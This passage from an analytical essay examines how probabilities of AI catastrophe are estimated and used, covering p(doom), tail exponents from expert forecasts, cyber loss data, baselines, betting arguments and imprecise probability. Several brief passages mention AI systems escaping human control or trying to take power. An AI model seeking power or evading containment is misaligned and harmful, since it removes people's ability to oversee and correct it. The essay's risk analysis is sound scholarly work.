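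The contrast is much weaker for a climate catastrophe, whose probability also rests largely on judgment. But climate researchers use emissions scenarios to separate what people will do from how the planet will respond, while a p(doom) usually combines how dangerous the technology is with what people will do about it. Some LEAP forecasters gave lower numbers because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous the technology is and still report very different probabilities if only one of them expects governments to act in time.

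## Whether fat-tail reasoning carries over to AI

Applied to AI, the argument from fat tails says that harm could range from trivial to enormous, and that the largest disasters account for most of the expected loss even though each is unlikely. A policy that makes them rarer is then worth a great deal, even if no such disaster would have happened anyway. The argument needs four premises:

- AI harm is a quantity with a scale.
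- Its probability falls more slowly than its badness rises.
- Something besides opinion determines how fast the probability falls.
- We can compare the tail with a baseline in which nobody takes precautions, and so work out what precautions achieve.

Climate economists can defend each of these at least in part. They measure warming in degrees, they have evidence from clouds and ice ages about the upper end, and they can project emissions without climate policy. They have the least support for the step from warming to damage.

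### Finding something to measure

P(doom) is the probability of a single event that either happens or doesn't, so a p(doom) of 10% describes a distribution with two outcomes and no tail. Raising the estimate to 20% doesn't make the distribution fat-tailed, because a tail requires probabilities for several sizes of harm.

Measuring the size of a catastrophe requires a unit. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, defines risk as the hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. Benthall then asks which outcomes could be similar to human extinction. Even extinction has no agreed size. It would kill about eight billion people, but also counting everyone who might have lived before the sun burns out gives a vastly larger number.

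Forecasters have tried to put deaths and money on the same scale, with very different results:

| Threshold | Deaths | Or damage of | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major harm event in the LEAP survey | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| One of the levels in AIRO | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| "Catastrophic" in the Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Not all of the rates in the table were meant as prices for a life, but anyone who plots deaths and dollars on a single curve has to choose a rate, and these differ by a factor of 20,000. Political harms are even harder to convert. Saeri and colleagues put authoritarian lock-in and a million deaths in the same class, but acknowledge that lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths.

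Incident records have a similar problem. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes a database of 1,600 reported AI incidents, sorted by a language model. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores their severity from 1, "negligible", to 5, "catastrophic", across ten kinds of harm. These scores can show whether serious incidents are becoming more common, but they can't yield a tail exponent unless someone converts them into losses, because the step from 4 to 5 has no definite size.

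Deaths are probably the best scale available. They leave out a lot, but people can count them, and the world's population sets an upper limit.

### An exceedance curve from expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of 2026 gives two points on such a curve. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. For an AI catastrophe, which means about 800 million deaths, the median is 2%. If a power law connects the two points, its exponent is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the sizes:

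a = ln(62/2) / ln(800,000,000/50) = 3.43/16.6 ≈ 0.2

This calculation treats the smaller event as one with 50 deaths. But an event can also qualify through damage alone, and at the rate the Forecasting Research Institute uses in AIRO, $100 billion in damage corresponds to about 45,000 deaths. If the smaller event is instead one with 45,000 deaths, the exponent is about 0.35. An event ten times as deadly would be 55% less likely with that exponent, and 38% less likely with an exponent of 0.2.

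The exponent stays low if we replace the 2% with the experts' estimates for slow and rapid AI progress and keep the 62% fixed:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | Exponent, starting from 50 deaths | Exponent, starting from 45,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (slow progress) | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 2% (no assumption about progress) | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 5% (rapid progress) | 0.15 | 0.26 |

All of these exponents are far below 1, the level at which the mean becomes infinite without a cap. Few people in this debate put the chance of a catastrophe low enough for the exponent to reach 1. It would have to be as low as 1 in 28,000 if the tail starts at 45,000 deaths, or 1 in 26 million if it starts at 50.

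If the curve continues at the same slope up to a cap of eight billion deaths, the expected number of deaths is between 110 and 125 million, and events that kill at least a tenth of humanity account for 92–97% of it. Events that kill fewer than a million people account for less than 0.1%. On these figures, the probability of harm falls more slowly than the harm grows.

But the calculation is fragile because it relies on a power law that nobody asked the experts about. The two medians leave a 60% chance of an event between the two thresholds, and the power law determines how deadly those events are. They would add 30 expected deaths if each killed 50 people, but 480 million, outweighing the catastrophes, if each killed just under 800 million.

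One question is also about a single event, while the other is about whether over a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. For the smaller event, forecasters mostly had in mind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. These may have little in common with whatever could kill 800 million people. The chance of at least one event also can't exceed 100%, which flattens the curve for smaller events. Replacing each probability with the number of events it implies raises the exponents slightly, to 0.23 and 0.40. The probabilities are also medians, and the means may be several times higher.

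World population also limits the curve. An event that kills 800 million people is only a factor of ten below the maximum, so nearly all of the expected harm comes from the short range between the two. The 2022 tournament collected forecasts for both ends of that range by 2100. Its AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction, which implies an exponent of 0.6, and its superforecasters' figures imply 0.75. Both exponents are higher than the one from LEAP but still below 1.

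Extinction may not belong on this curve. A natural pandemic might kill any share of the population, and each larger share is harder to reach because survivors are scattered or immune. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might either contain it early with few deaths or fail and all die. In that case, extinction is a separate lump of probability, and we can learn little about it from the frequency of smaller disasters. Harford's hope that observable losses might inform estimates of larger ones depends on the same processes producing both. A lump also has no exponent, and as Pindyck's objection to Weitzman suggests, only its total probability matters.

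### What loss data can support

Cyber losses are the closest risk to AI catastrophe for which tails have been fitted to data. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that estimate their tail exponent at between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examines losses from 2008 to 2020 and finds that they generally have an infinite mean in every business sector. Its estimates come from the Hill method, which infers the exponent from the largest losses in a sample. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean, so no premium based on the average loss would be enough, which casts doubt on whether such losses can be insured.

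Cyber losses aren't unusual in this respect. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* also collects these estimates:

| Type of loss | Tail exponent |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.6–0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7–1.2, six of them below 1 |
| Marine losses of a French insurer | about 0.9 |
| Fire losses recorded by a Belgian reinsurance broker | about 1 |
| Most major damage in a Swiss solvency standard | 1–2 |

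So a fat tail for AI-related losses would not be unusual, but the data don't support the slope implied by the experts' forecasts. If we start from their 62% and use an exponent of 0.65, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is about 0.1% if the tail starts at 45,000 deaths, or 0.001% if it starts at 50. The experts' 2% is almost 20 times the first figure and about 1,500 times the second. Either they overestimate the chance of the largest disasters, or they expect those disasters to come from something other than a bigger version of today's losses. We can't tell which from cyber data, because money lost to hackers is a poor guide to deaths and nobody has observed a cyberattack close to this scale.

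The cyber exponents also come from data that predate attacks by AI agents. If AI only doubled the number of attacks, large losses of every size would become roughly twice as likely, and the exponent would stay the same. The exponent would fall if AI made the largest attacks grow faster than the small ones. Applying the old exponent to future attacks means assuming that this won't happen.

Engineers have estimated the probability of disasters they had almost no experience of by studying smaller failures they could observe. Jackson and colleagues take the 1975 US Reactor Safety Study as their model. It broke the catastrophic failure of a nuclear reactor down into component failures and human errors, gave each a probability and combined them. The method requires a reasonably complete list of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues think this requirement is reasonable for reactors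 but not for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests another source of evidence. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would help estimate the size of the harm, since insurers know a lot about what a failed power grid or payment system costs, but it would help much less in estimating how likely the scenario is.

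The lower part of the curve can be tested fairly soon, which can show whether the experts exaggerate the smaller risks. The LEAP experts think that if a major harm event happens by 2050, there is an even chance that it happens by 2035, which puts the chance of one by 2035 at about 31%. For events that kill hundreds of millions, the slope is still based on opinion. Climate scientists, by contrast, have evidence from periods when the whole planet was several degrees warmer or colder.

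### An uncertain probability and an uncertain temperature

Uncertainty about a probability and uncertainty about a magnitude affect expected loss differently. People sometimes overlook this difference when they treat the wide spread in p(doom) estimates as a kind of fat tail.

Suppose climate sensitivity is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5°C, and damage grows with the square of the warming. The average of the two squares, 2.25 and 20.25, is 11.25. If sensitivity were known to be 3°C, the square would be 9. The uncertainty raises expected damage by 25%, because the high value adds more than the low value takes away. The increase would be larger if damage grew with a higher power of the warming.

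Suppose the probability of catastrophe, p, is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The expected loss is then 10% of the loss from a catastrophe, the same as if p were known to be 10%. This loss is proportional to p, with no curved damage function, so spreading p out around the same mean doesn't change the expected loss.

The spread can still matter in other ways. If p is a yearly risk, uncertainty about it lowers the total risk over many years. A risk known to be 1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. If the yearly risk is instead equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the chance is 47%. The total can't exceed 100%, so the higher rate raises it by less than the lower rate reduces it.

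Uncertainty about p also makes research valuable. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and a safeguard that removes the risk completely costs 5. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the expected loss without the safeguard is 10, so it's worth buying. If research could first reveal which value is right, people would buy the safeguard only at 19%. They would pay 5 half the time and accept an expected loss of 1 the other half, for an average of 3. The research would be worth up to 2, or two fifths of the cost of the safeguard.

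Finally, an average over rival views can be much higher than most people's estimates. The sceptics who debated AI risk in 2023 ended with a median estimate of 0.12%, and the concerned group with 20%. Someone who trusts both groups equally gets about 10%, nearly all of it from the concerned group. In the same way, the slower-thinning tail dominated the average of Weitzman's two scientists. This part of his reasoning does carry over to AI, but someone has to decide how much to trust each side.

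### An attempt to dissolve the risk

An entry in a 2022 essay contest drew the opposite lesson from uncertainty about p, arguing that AI risk largely disappears once we account for the uncertainty in each step toward catastrophe. Its author asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's chain. Multiplying the typical answers for the six steps gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

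The author then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by taking the probability for each step from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the six probabilities. One very low answer makes the product tiny, and high answers elsewhere can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% of them were at least 50%. The headline estimate was 1.6%.

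That figure is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n forecasts, and converts the result back to a probability. For probabilities of 1% and 19%, this gives 4.6%, while the ordinary average is 10%. When the forecasts are small and spread out, this method gives a lower result than the ordinary average.

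Critics replied that the arithmetic mean is what matters for a single event, and they are right about expected loss. In the simulation, worlds where the risk exceeds 35% have a 7.6% chance. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, more than the supposed total of 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%.

The essay borrowed its method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the galaxy holds a million other civilisations or none. The average is half a million, but there is a 50% chance of none, so seeing none shouldn't surprise anyone. People had been using an average number of civilisations to answer a question about a probability. With AI catastrophe, the quantity in question is already a probability. The 50% in the coin example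 is itself the arithmetic mean of a 100% chance of no other civilisations under one outcome of the toss and a 0% chance under the other.

The geometric mean of odds has done well in tests of how to combine several people's forecasts, which gives the essay's method some support. It may give a better best guess if respondents differ only because of random errors. But the essay also claimed that we probably live in a low-risk world. That claim treats the artificial forecasts as different ways the world might be, and that reading requires an arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

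Mixing the answers from different respondents also lowers the result. If one forecaster gives each of the six steps 50% and another gives each 90%, their products are 1.6% and 53%, which average 27%. If we shuffle their answers, each step still averages 70%, but the product averages only 12%. Shuffling assumes that a person's answers on different steps are independent. In the survey, the arithmetic mean was about 17% when each person's six answers stayed together and 9.65% after shuffling. The correlations between most of the answers were only modest, but they were large enough to make this difference.

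So the choice of average and the shuffling produced most of the dissolving. The essay's practical advice is better supported. It urged funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, especially whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. As the safeguard example shows, that advice follows from the spread of p and doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

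### The best case for carrying the argument over

The best argument for treating AI like climate change is that the worst outcomes dominate both risks, and it does not depend on tail exponents. Jackson and colleagues trace this emphasis on unlikely but enormous harms to early philosophical and technical work on AI catastrophe. Weitzman's test of precedent and known limits also supports the comparison.

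Under his formula for extinction, the exact probability may matter little. With a λ of 1,000, society would be justified in paying 79% of consumption to remove the risk at the superforecasters' probability of 0.38%, and 97% at the AI experts' 3%, which is eight times higher. If an effective remedy costs less than 79% of consumption, society should adopt it without waiting for forecasters to agree.

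This argument relies on a large loss and a probability that isn't tiny. It doesn't need a fat tail, so it avoids the objection that p(doom) has none. But it depends on the size of λ. With a λ of 100, which Weitzman thought plausible for an individual, the two payments fall to 28% and 75%, and the disagreement matters again. It also depends on p staying well above zero. If p is one in a million, even a λ of 1,000 justifies paying only 0.1% of consumption. Measurements help to rule out both negligible and extreme warming for climate change, but for AI, a p of 0.38% and a p of one in a million both rest on judgment.

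The formula also gives the price of removing the risk entirely, and no AI policy is guaranteed to do that. To value a real policy, we need to know how much it would reduce p, which requires an estimate of p without the policy.

### The missing baseline

Deciding whether to deflect asteroids requires the probability of an impact if nobody acts, which astronomers can estimate from orbits and craters. If they were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be near zero, but that wouldn't mean they could stop. For climate change, economists can project emissions without climate policy, because a company gains almost nothing from the warming that its own cuts prevent.

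Critics of p(doom) object that AI has no such baseline. The risk exists only because people build AI, and developers work on safety all the time because customers want systems that follow instructions. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files, for example, is both unsafe and hard to sell. On this view, forecasts of the risk "without precautions" describe a world that could never exist, because much of the safety work in the AI systems of 2050 will be part of what makes them useful.

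*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a survey of people who work on AI safety and governance. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in the next 50 years was about 5%, rising to about 25% if nobody makes a directed effort to prevent it. The gap between the two figures reflects how much the respondents think their own profession reduces the risk, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

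Saeri and colleagues asked about two scenarios for the five years to 2030. In one, companies and governments carry on as they are. In the other, they also take pragmatic, cost-effective measures:

| Risk | Chance of a catastrophic outcome, current practice | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

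The expected benefit is large, but the baseline already includes every precaution now in use. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the measures short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They can't tell whether the largest reductions are for risks that are easier to manage or for risks that started higher.

The historical record has the same mixture of risk and precaution. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and on June 12 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's later models. If those models cause little harm, observers won't know how much of that is due to the models themselves and how much to the restrictions.

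The objection is serious, but the baseline for climate change also includes some emissions cuts. Renewable energy became cheap, companies bought it partly to save money, and modellers lowered their highest scenario. They treat commercially attractive cuts as part of the baseline and count only further cuts as policy. For AI, the baseline could likewise include the safety work that developers do because it is profitable, and precaution would mean anything beyond that. Saeri and colleagues explain that the two differ because a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Customers will punish a company whose agent deletes their files, but they can't easily detect a one-in-a-thousand chance that its next model contributes to a catastrophe.

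Drawing this line in practice is much harder than measuring emissions, because the same technique can make a product better and a catastrophe less likely. But a policy decision only requires comparing two specified policies, such as releasing a model now or after three months of outside testing, so there is no need to estimate the risk in a world without any safety work. The Forecasting Research Institute's paper on AIRO includes preliminary forecasts of this kind. They are still judgments, but they estimate the difference in risk that the decision depends on. If testing lowered the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, it would reduce expected deaths by at least four million, whether that chance started at 2% or at 20%.

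## Whether AI uncertainty lies beyond probability

Anyone who compares releasing a model now with testing it for three more months needs some view of how likely a catastrophe is under each plan. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think this view amounts to a probability even if nobody writes it down. Their opponents reply that nobody has good grounds for assigning a probability to AI catastrophe, and some add that nobody can list the events that would need probabilities.

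### What bets reveal

In the 1920s and 1930s, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently tied belief to betting. On their view, a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If someone prices a ticket on a huge AI cyberattack by 2030 at 30 cents, and a ticket on no such attack at 60 cents, an opponent can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. If the prices added up to $1.10, the opponent could sell both tickets to that person and again gain 10 cents.

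A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Only betting prices that obey the rules of probability are safe from one. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, calls this the most famous justification for the Bayesian view of belief, and notes that it assumes people's betting prices match their beliefs.

By the same logic, a government that refuses to put a number on AI risk still acts on one. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 5%. Officials who turn it down because nobody can know the probability are acting as if it were below 5%, and nobody can challenge that figure because they never stated it. But 5% is only an upper limit. The officials might have 4% in mind or one in a million, or they might doubt that the safeguard works.

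Bets reveal even less about people's beliefs about extinction. Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays if everyone dies, so it is worthless at any p(doom). A ticket that pays in 2050 if humanity survives is worth the same as a bond that matures in 2050, because the bond is also useless if everyone is dead. Someone worried about extinction could take $100 now and promise to repay $200 in 2050, but so could someone who is short of cash. The amount people will pay for precautions is better evidence of their beliefs.

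The betting argument also assumes that people buy and sell at the same price. Someone who finds the odds of the cyberattack ambiguous might buy the ticket for up to 20 cents but sell it only for 40 cents or more. For the opposite ticket, the prices are 60 and 80 cents. An opponent would have to pay at least $1.20 for both tickets or sell them both for at most 80 cents, losing money either way. This person misses some good bets but is safe from a Dutch book.

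In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) tries to close this gap with two bets. Imagine a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then more toothpaste. Suppose you can say only that the chance of toothpaste next is between 10% and 80%. The first bet costs you $10 if toothpaste comes next and pays $15 if it doesn't. The second, offered immediately afterwards, reverses the payoffs. Together they guarantee a gain of $5. But the first bet loses $5 on average if the chance is 80%, and the second loses $7.50 on average if it is 10%. If you value each bet at its least favourable probability, you reject both and pass up a certain $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them.

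A person who knows that both bets are coming can avoid the mistake by planning to accept both, which together guarantee a gain. Chandler replies to Elga that at least one kind of model with many probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker rule for sequences of choices, and that Elga gives no good reason to insist on the stronger rule. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* describes a method that favours known odds but that no series of bets can exploit. People with a range of probabilities have to plan carefully, but the betting arguments don't show that they must pick one number.

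### Savage's sure-thing principle

Savage started from preferences instead of betting prices. Another of Ellsberg's urns shows which of his axioms ambiguity-averse people break. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Bet | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| B | nothing | $100 | nothing |
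| C | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| D | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, which violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, people should ignore any event in which their options have the same result. A and B pay the same if the ball is blue, and so do C and D. If we cover the blue column, C is identical to A and D is identical to B, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

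Defenders of ambiguity aversion answer that the blue column changes how much a person knows about the odds. The chance of winning is one third with A and anywhere from zero to two thirds with B. It is exactly two thirds with D and anywhere from one third to one with C. Adding $100 for blue turns the vague bet on green into a bet with known odds, so someone who cares about known odds has a reason to take the blue column into account. Other critics, such as the economist Truman Bewley, keep the sure-thing principle but drop Savage's requirement that people can rank every pair of options.

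This doesn't show that disliking ambiguity is rational. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that economists had failed to justify choices like those above. Nehring agreed with them in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), but proposed that people facing ambiguity should look for robust choices, which do reasonably well across the admissible probabilities. How robust a choice is depends on the alternatives, so a sensible person may break the usual consistency conditions when the options change. The dispute is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

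### Whether anyone has grounds for a number

Milton Friedman, following Savage, rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. Sunstein replies that we could do the same with his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars, strangers and mysterious noises. Their choices imply probabilities, but the dogs may still have no idea what the real dangers are.

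Sunstein borrows another example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could come up with a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein then asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60%. There are no frequencies from which to estimate it, and he sees no basis on which a Bayesian could choose a number. He thinks such uncertainty can arise because an event is unprecedented, because the parts of a system interact unpredictably, or because too many factors affect the result, and all three reasons apply to advanced AI.

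The Labradors weaken the argument that a hidden probability already guides policy. They don't refute Savage, who never claimed that a person's probabilities were objective. His axioms require only that those probabilities be consistent with one another, so someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 90% can both satisfy them. A probability inferred from a regulator's past decisions therefore describes the regulator, and it gives nobody else a reason to believe that AI is that dangerous.

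Sunstein also concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty, in which we can't even narrow the range of probabilities, is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually say something like "above 1% but below 5%". The disagreement about AI is therefore partly about whether anyone can justify limits like these.

### Radical uncertainty and the alien starship

Some people are reassured by the claim that nobody can know how AI will turn out. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism". He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do and nobody can foresee the effects of AI, so every specific scenario is unlikely. He distrusts long arguments for doom because destruction is much easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together. Cowen supports work on making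 AI safe and has funded some of it, but he wants society to "take the plunge".

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Tyler Cowen of reasoning that since we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, the outcome would be extremely uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't make the chance of an attack 1%, because anyone could add more peaceful motives to the list. Past cases don't settle the probability either. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, but each time a more intelligent human species appeared, its predecessor died out.

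Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't imply safety, and Cowen's premise doesn't even imply a low p(doom). Suppose AI could lead to 200 futures, each with a probability of 0.5%. Each is unlikely, but if 20 end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 10%.

Cowen's better argument is that stopping AI would not bring back the stability of recent decades, because war and new technology are ending it anyway, so people have to choose between uncertain futures. This is a fair point about what would happen without AI. But he also predicts that AI will bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and perhaps prolong American dominance. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, he cannot foresee these benefits either.

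Alexander's alternative also has a problem, because the probability it gives depends on how we divide up the possibilities. He holds that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But if we are equally ignorant about three outcomes (extinction, a disaster that some people survive, and no disaster), the same reasoning gives extinction a probability of one third. Similarly, a uniform prior on climate sensitivity gives a different answer from a uniform prior on the feedback factor. Alexander himself makes this objection to counting scenarios about the aliens.

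His own estimates for AI are below 50%. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% in his reply to Cowen and at 20% by 2100 in a later post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He says there that people who find 50% absurd do so because they know a lot, including that most technologies don't destroy the world. He also explains that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and not the amount of knowledge behind it, which people can ask about separately.

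### A number and what lies behind it

US intelligence officers have had to decide whether the uncertainty in their own estimates lies beyond probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, describe how Barack Obama heard estimates ranging from 30 or 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound, and found the discussion confusing. They argue that analysts can always condense such a range into a single number, and that doing so is clearer and loses nothing logically.

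Condensing a range requires weights, however, and someone with no grounds for choosing them has no average to report, as with Weitzman's prior.

Defenders of imprecise probability therefore keep the whole range of probabilities. As early as 1854, George Boole called it "unphilosophical" to insist that the strength of an expectation must fit a numerical scale (reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*). The economist Manski criticises policy analysts for feigning certainty and wants them to predict intervals instead of points. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies the approach to AI using credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that all count as plausible. It compares regulation to a stress test, in which a regulator checks whether a position is acceptable across the whole set.

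Someone still has to choose the limits of a set of probabilities. Suppose we find evidence that is ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Bayes's rule lowers a range of 2–20% to about 0.2–2.4%. But a range that includes every value between 0 and 100% stays the same, because some starting points are so close to certainty that the evidence hardly moves them. Someone who begins in total ignorance can therefore never learn anything, and starting with 2–20% instead requires a judgment about which probabilities to exclude.

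In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose reporting a single probability along with how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much the estimate could change with further study. They consider evidence unreliable if the conclusion depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

These can vary independently. In 2007 American analysts were almost certain that a reactor in Syria belonged to a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the rest of the programme and reported low confidence. George W. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor. It was years from producing weapons material, and there was time to learn more. The evidence on bin Laden's location was weaker and opinions differed more, but by the spring of 2011 the agencies had run out of useful ways to investigate. Obama saw nothing to gain from waiting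 and ordered the raid.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether such details matter to the people who use them. They gave 223 national security professionals short scenarios, such as a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. They also varied the description of the evidence, the amount of disagreement and the prospect of learning more. Each of these separately influenced the officials' judgments.

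A report in this form on AI catastrophe by 2050 might start with the LEAP experts' median of 2%. It would then explain that this estimate rests mostly on prior beliefs and that informed people's estimates on similar questions differ more than a hundredfold. It would add that eight weeks of debate changed few minds, but that the pace of AI progress by 2030 should show whether the experts' 1% or their 5% is the relevant figure. This is much more useful than 2% alone. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends combining interval probabilities with a statement of the "strength of knowledge" so that decision makers can judge whether to gather more data.

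Under expected utility theory, the weakness of the evidence behind a probability doesn't affect what to do unless someone can improve that evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the weakness still matters ethically, because many people think governments should not harm anyone without concrete justification. Courts, for instance, don't convict people on stereotypes, however certain the jurors feel. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry about AI restrictions that rest on speculative numbers. Blocking a model harms its developer without proof that the model is dangerous, but the same principle also counts against releasing a model before it is shown to be safe, because that puts everyone else at risk.

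### Events that nobody has imagined

We can assign a range of probabilities, however wide, only to an event we can describe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that for the most advanced AI we can't describe many of the relevant events. The paper contrasts AI with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Climate scientists likewise have defined quantities, such as temperature and sea level, and models that predict them.

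Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that no one has imagined. Events can move from unimagined to imagined and from imagined to observed, but never back. The purpose of "dark speculation" is to imagine more catastrophes before they happen. A team writes a detailed story of a disaster, a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would occur and how much it would cost, and the process repeats with a new story.

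For each type of risk, they describe a running total that changes over time t:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

αt is a steady trend, and σw(t) is ordinary random fluctuation. Each Z is the loss from one catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes so far. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year and cost ξ on average, so the expected loss from them is λ × ξ per year. Analysts can estimate λ and ξ from records for observed events, but the underwriters have to supply both for imagined ones.

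Suppose the observed type happens once every two years and costs $10 billion, and an imagined type would happen once a century and cost $2 trillion. The expected annual losses are $5 billion and $20 billion, or $25 billion in total. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and notices only a quarter of the imagined risk would estimate $10 billion, which is $15 billion too low by the underwriters' figures.

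Carpenter and colleagues take their model from the US exercise in which insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one of its scenarios, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres to the north-east. Insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter's group sketches an AI version in which a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it in twenty New York subway cars.

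In the exercise, insurers mainly estimate losses, and the precise details help them do so. The same details make the frequency almost impossible to estimate, because the chance of that exact bomb at that exact corner is practically zero. Underwriters would need to estimate the chance of any radiological attack in any city, and a vivid story about Atlanta provides little evidence about that.

Carpenter and colleagues admit that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check" on the estimates. They assume that the underwriters' random errors average out to zero, and they measure the unspeculative analyst's error against the underwriters' figures instead of the truth. If the imagined disaster would happen only once in a thousand years, the true total is $7 billion a year. The underwriters' $25 billion is then $18 billion too high, while an analyst who ignored the imagined disaster would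 be only $2 billion too low. Keeping the underwriters separate from the storytellers may help them resist a frightening story, but it doesn't give them the right rate.

The formula also requires a finite average loss, which is questionable for risks like the cyber losses with tail exponents of 0.6–0.7. The model assumes that catastrophes occur independently, so, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out cases in which one successful attack makes others more likely.

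So the procedure produces only subjective probabilities, and for AI they would be better-organised guesses. It could still be worth doing, because once somebody has described the subway attack, security agencies can look for points at which to interrupt it, even if they have no accurate estimate of λ.

An incomplete list of routes to catastrophe is also less of an obstacle to p(doom) than Carpenter and colleagues suggest. They appeal to the mathematical requirement that events be describable before we can give them probabilities. "AI kills at least 10% of humanity" meets that requirement, and it covers every route to that outcome, including the ones nobody has thought of. The missing routes still make the probability hard to estimate, because we don't know how much to add for them.

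### Four hard cases

Real dangers are hard to sort into those where scientists can define and model the harm, so that probability works, and those where they can't. Even an asteroid impact, which seems the easiest to place, involves both kinds of uncertainty. In February 2025, NASA's estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell below 0.01% within a week as astronomers measured its orbit. This is close to Knight's measurable risk. But the chance that a large impact would cause civilisation to collapse also depends on how people would respond to failed harvests, which astronomers can't measure.

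Uncertainty about climate sensitivity would be partly risk and partly ambiguity. The evidence largely settles the central range but not the far tail, so the uncertainty is close to risk at 3°C and much more ambiguous at 10°C.

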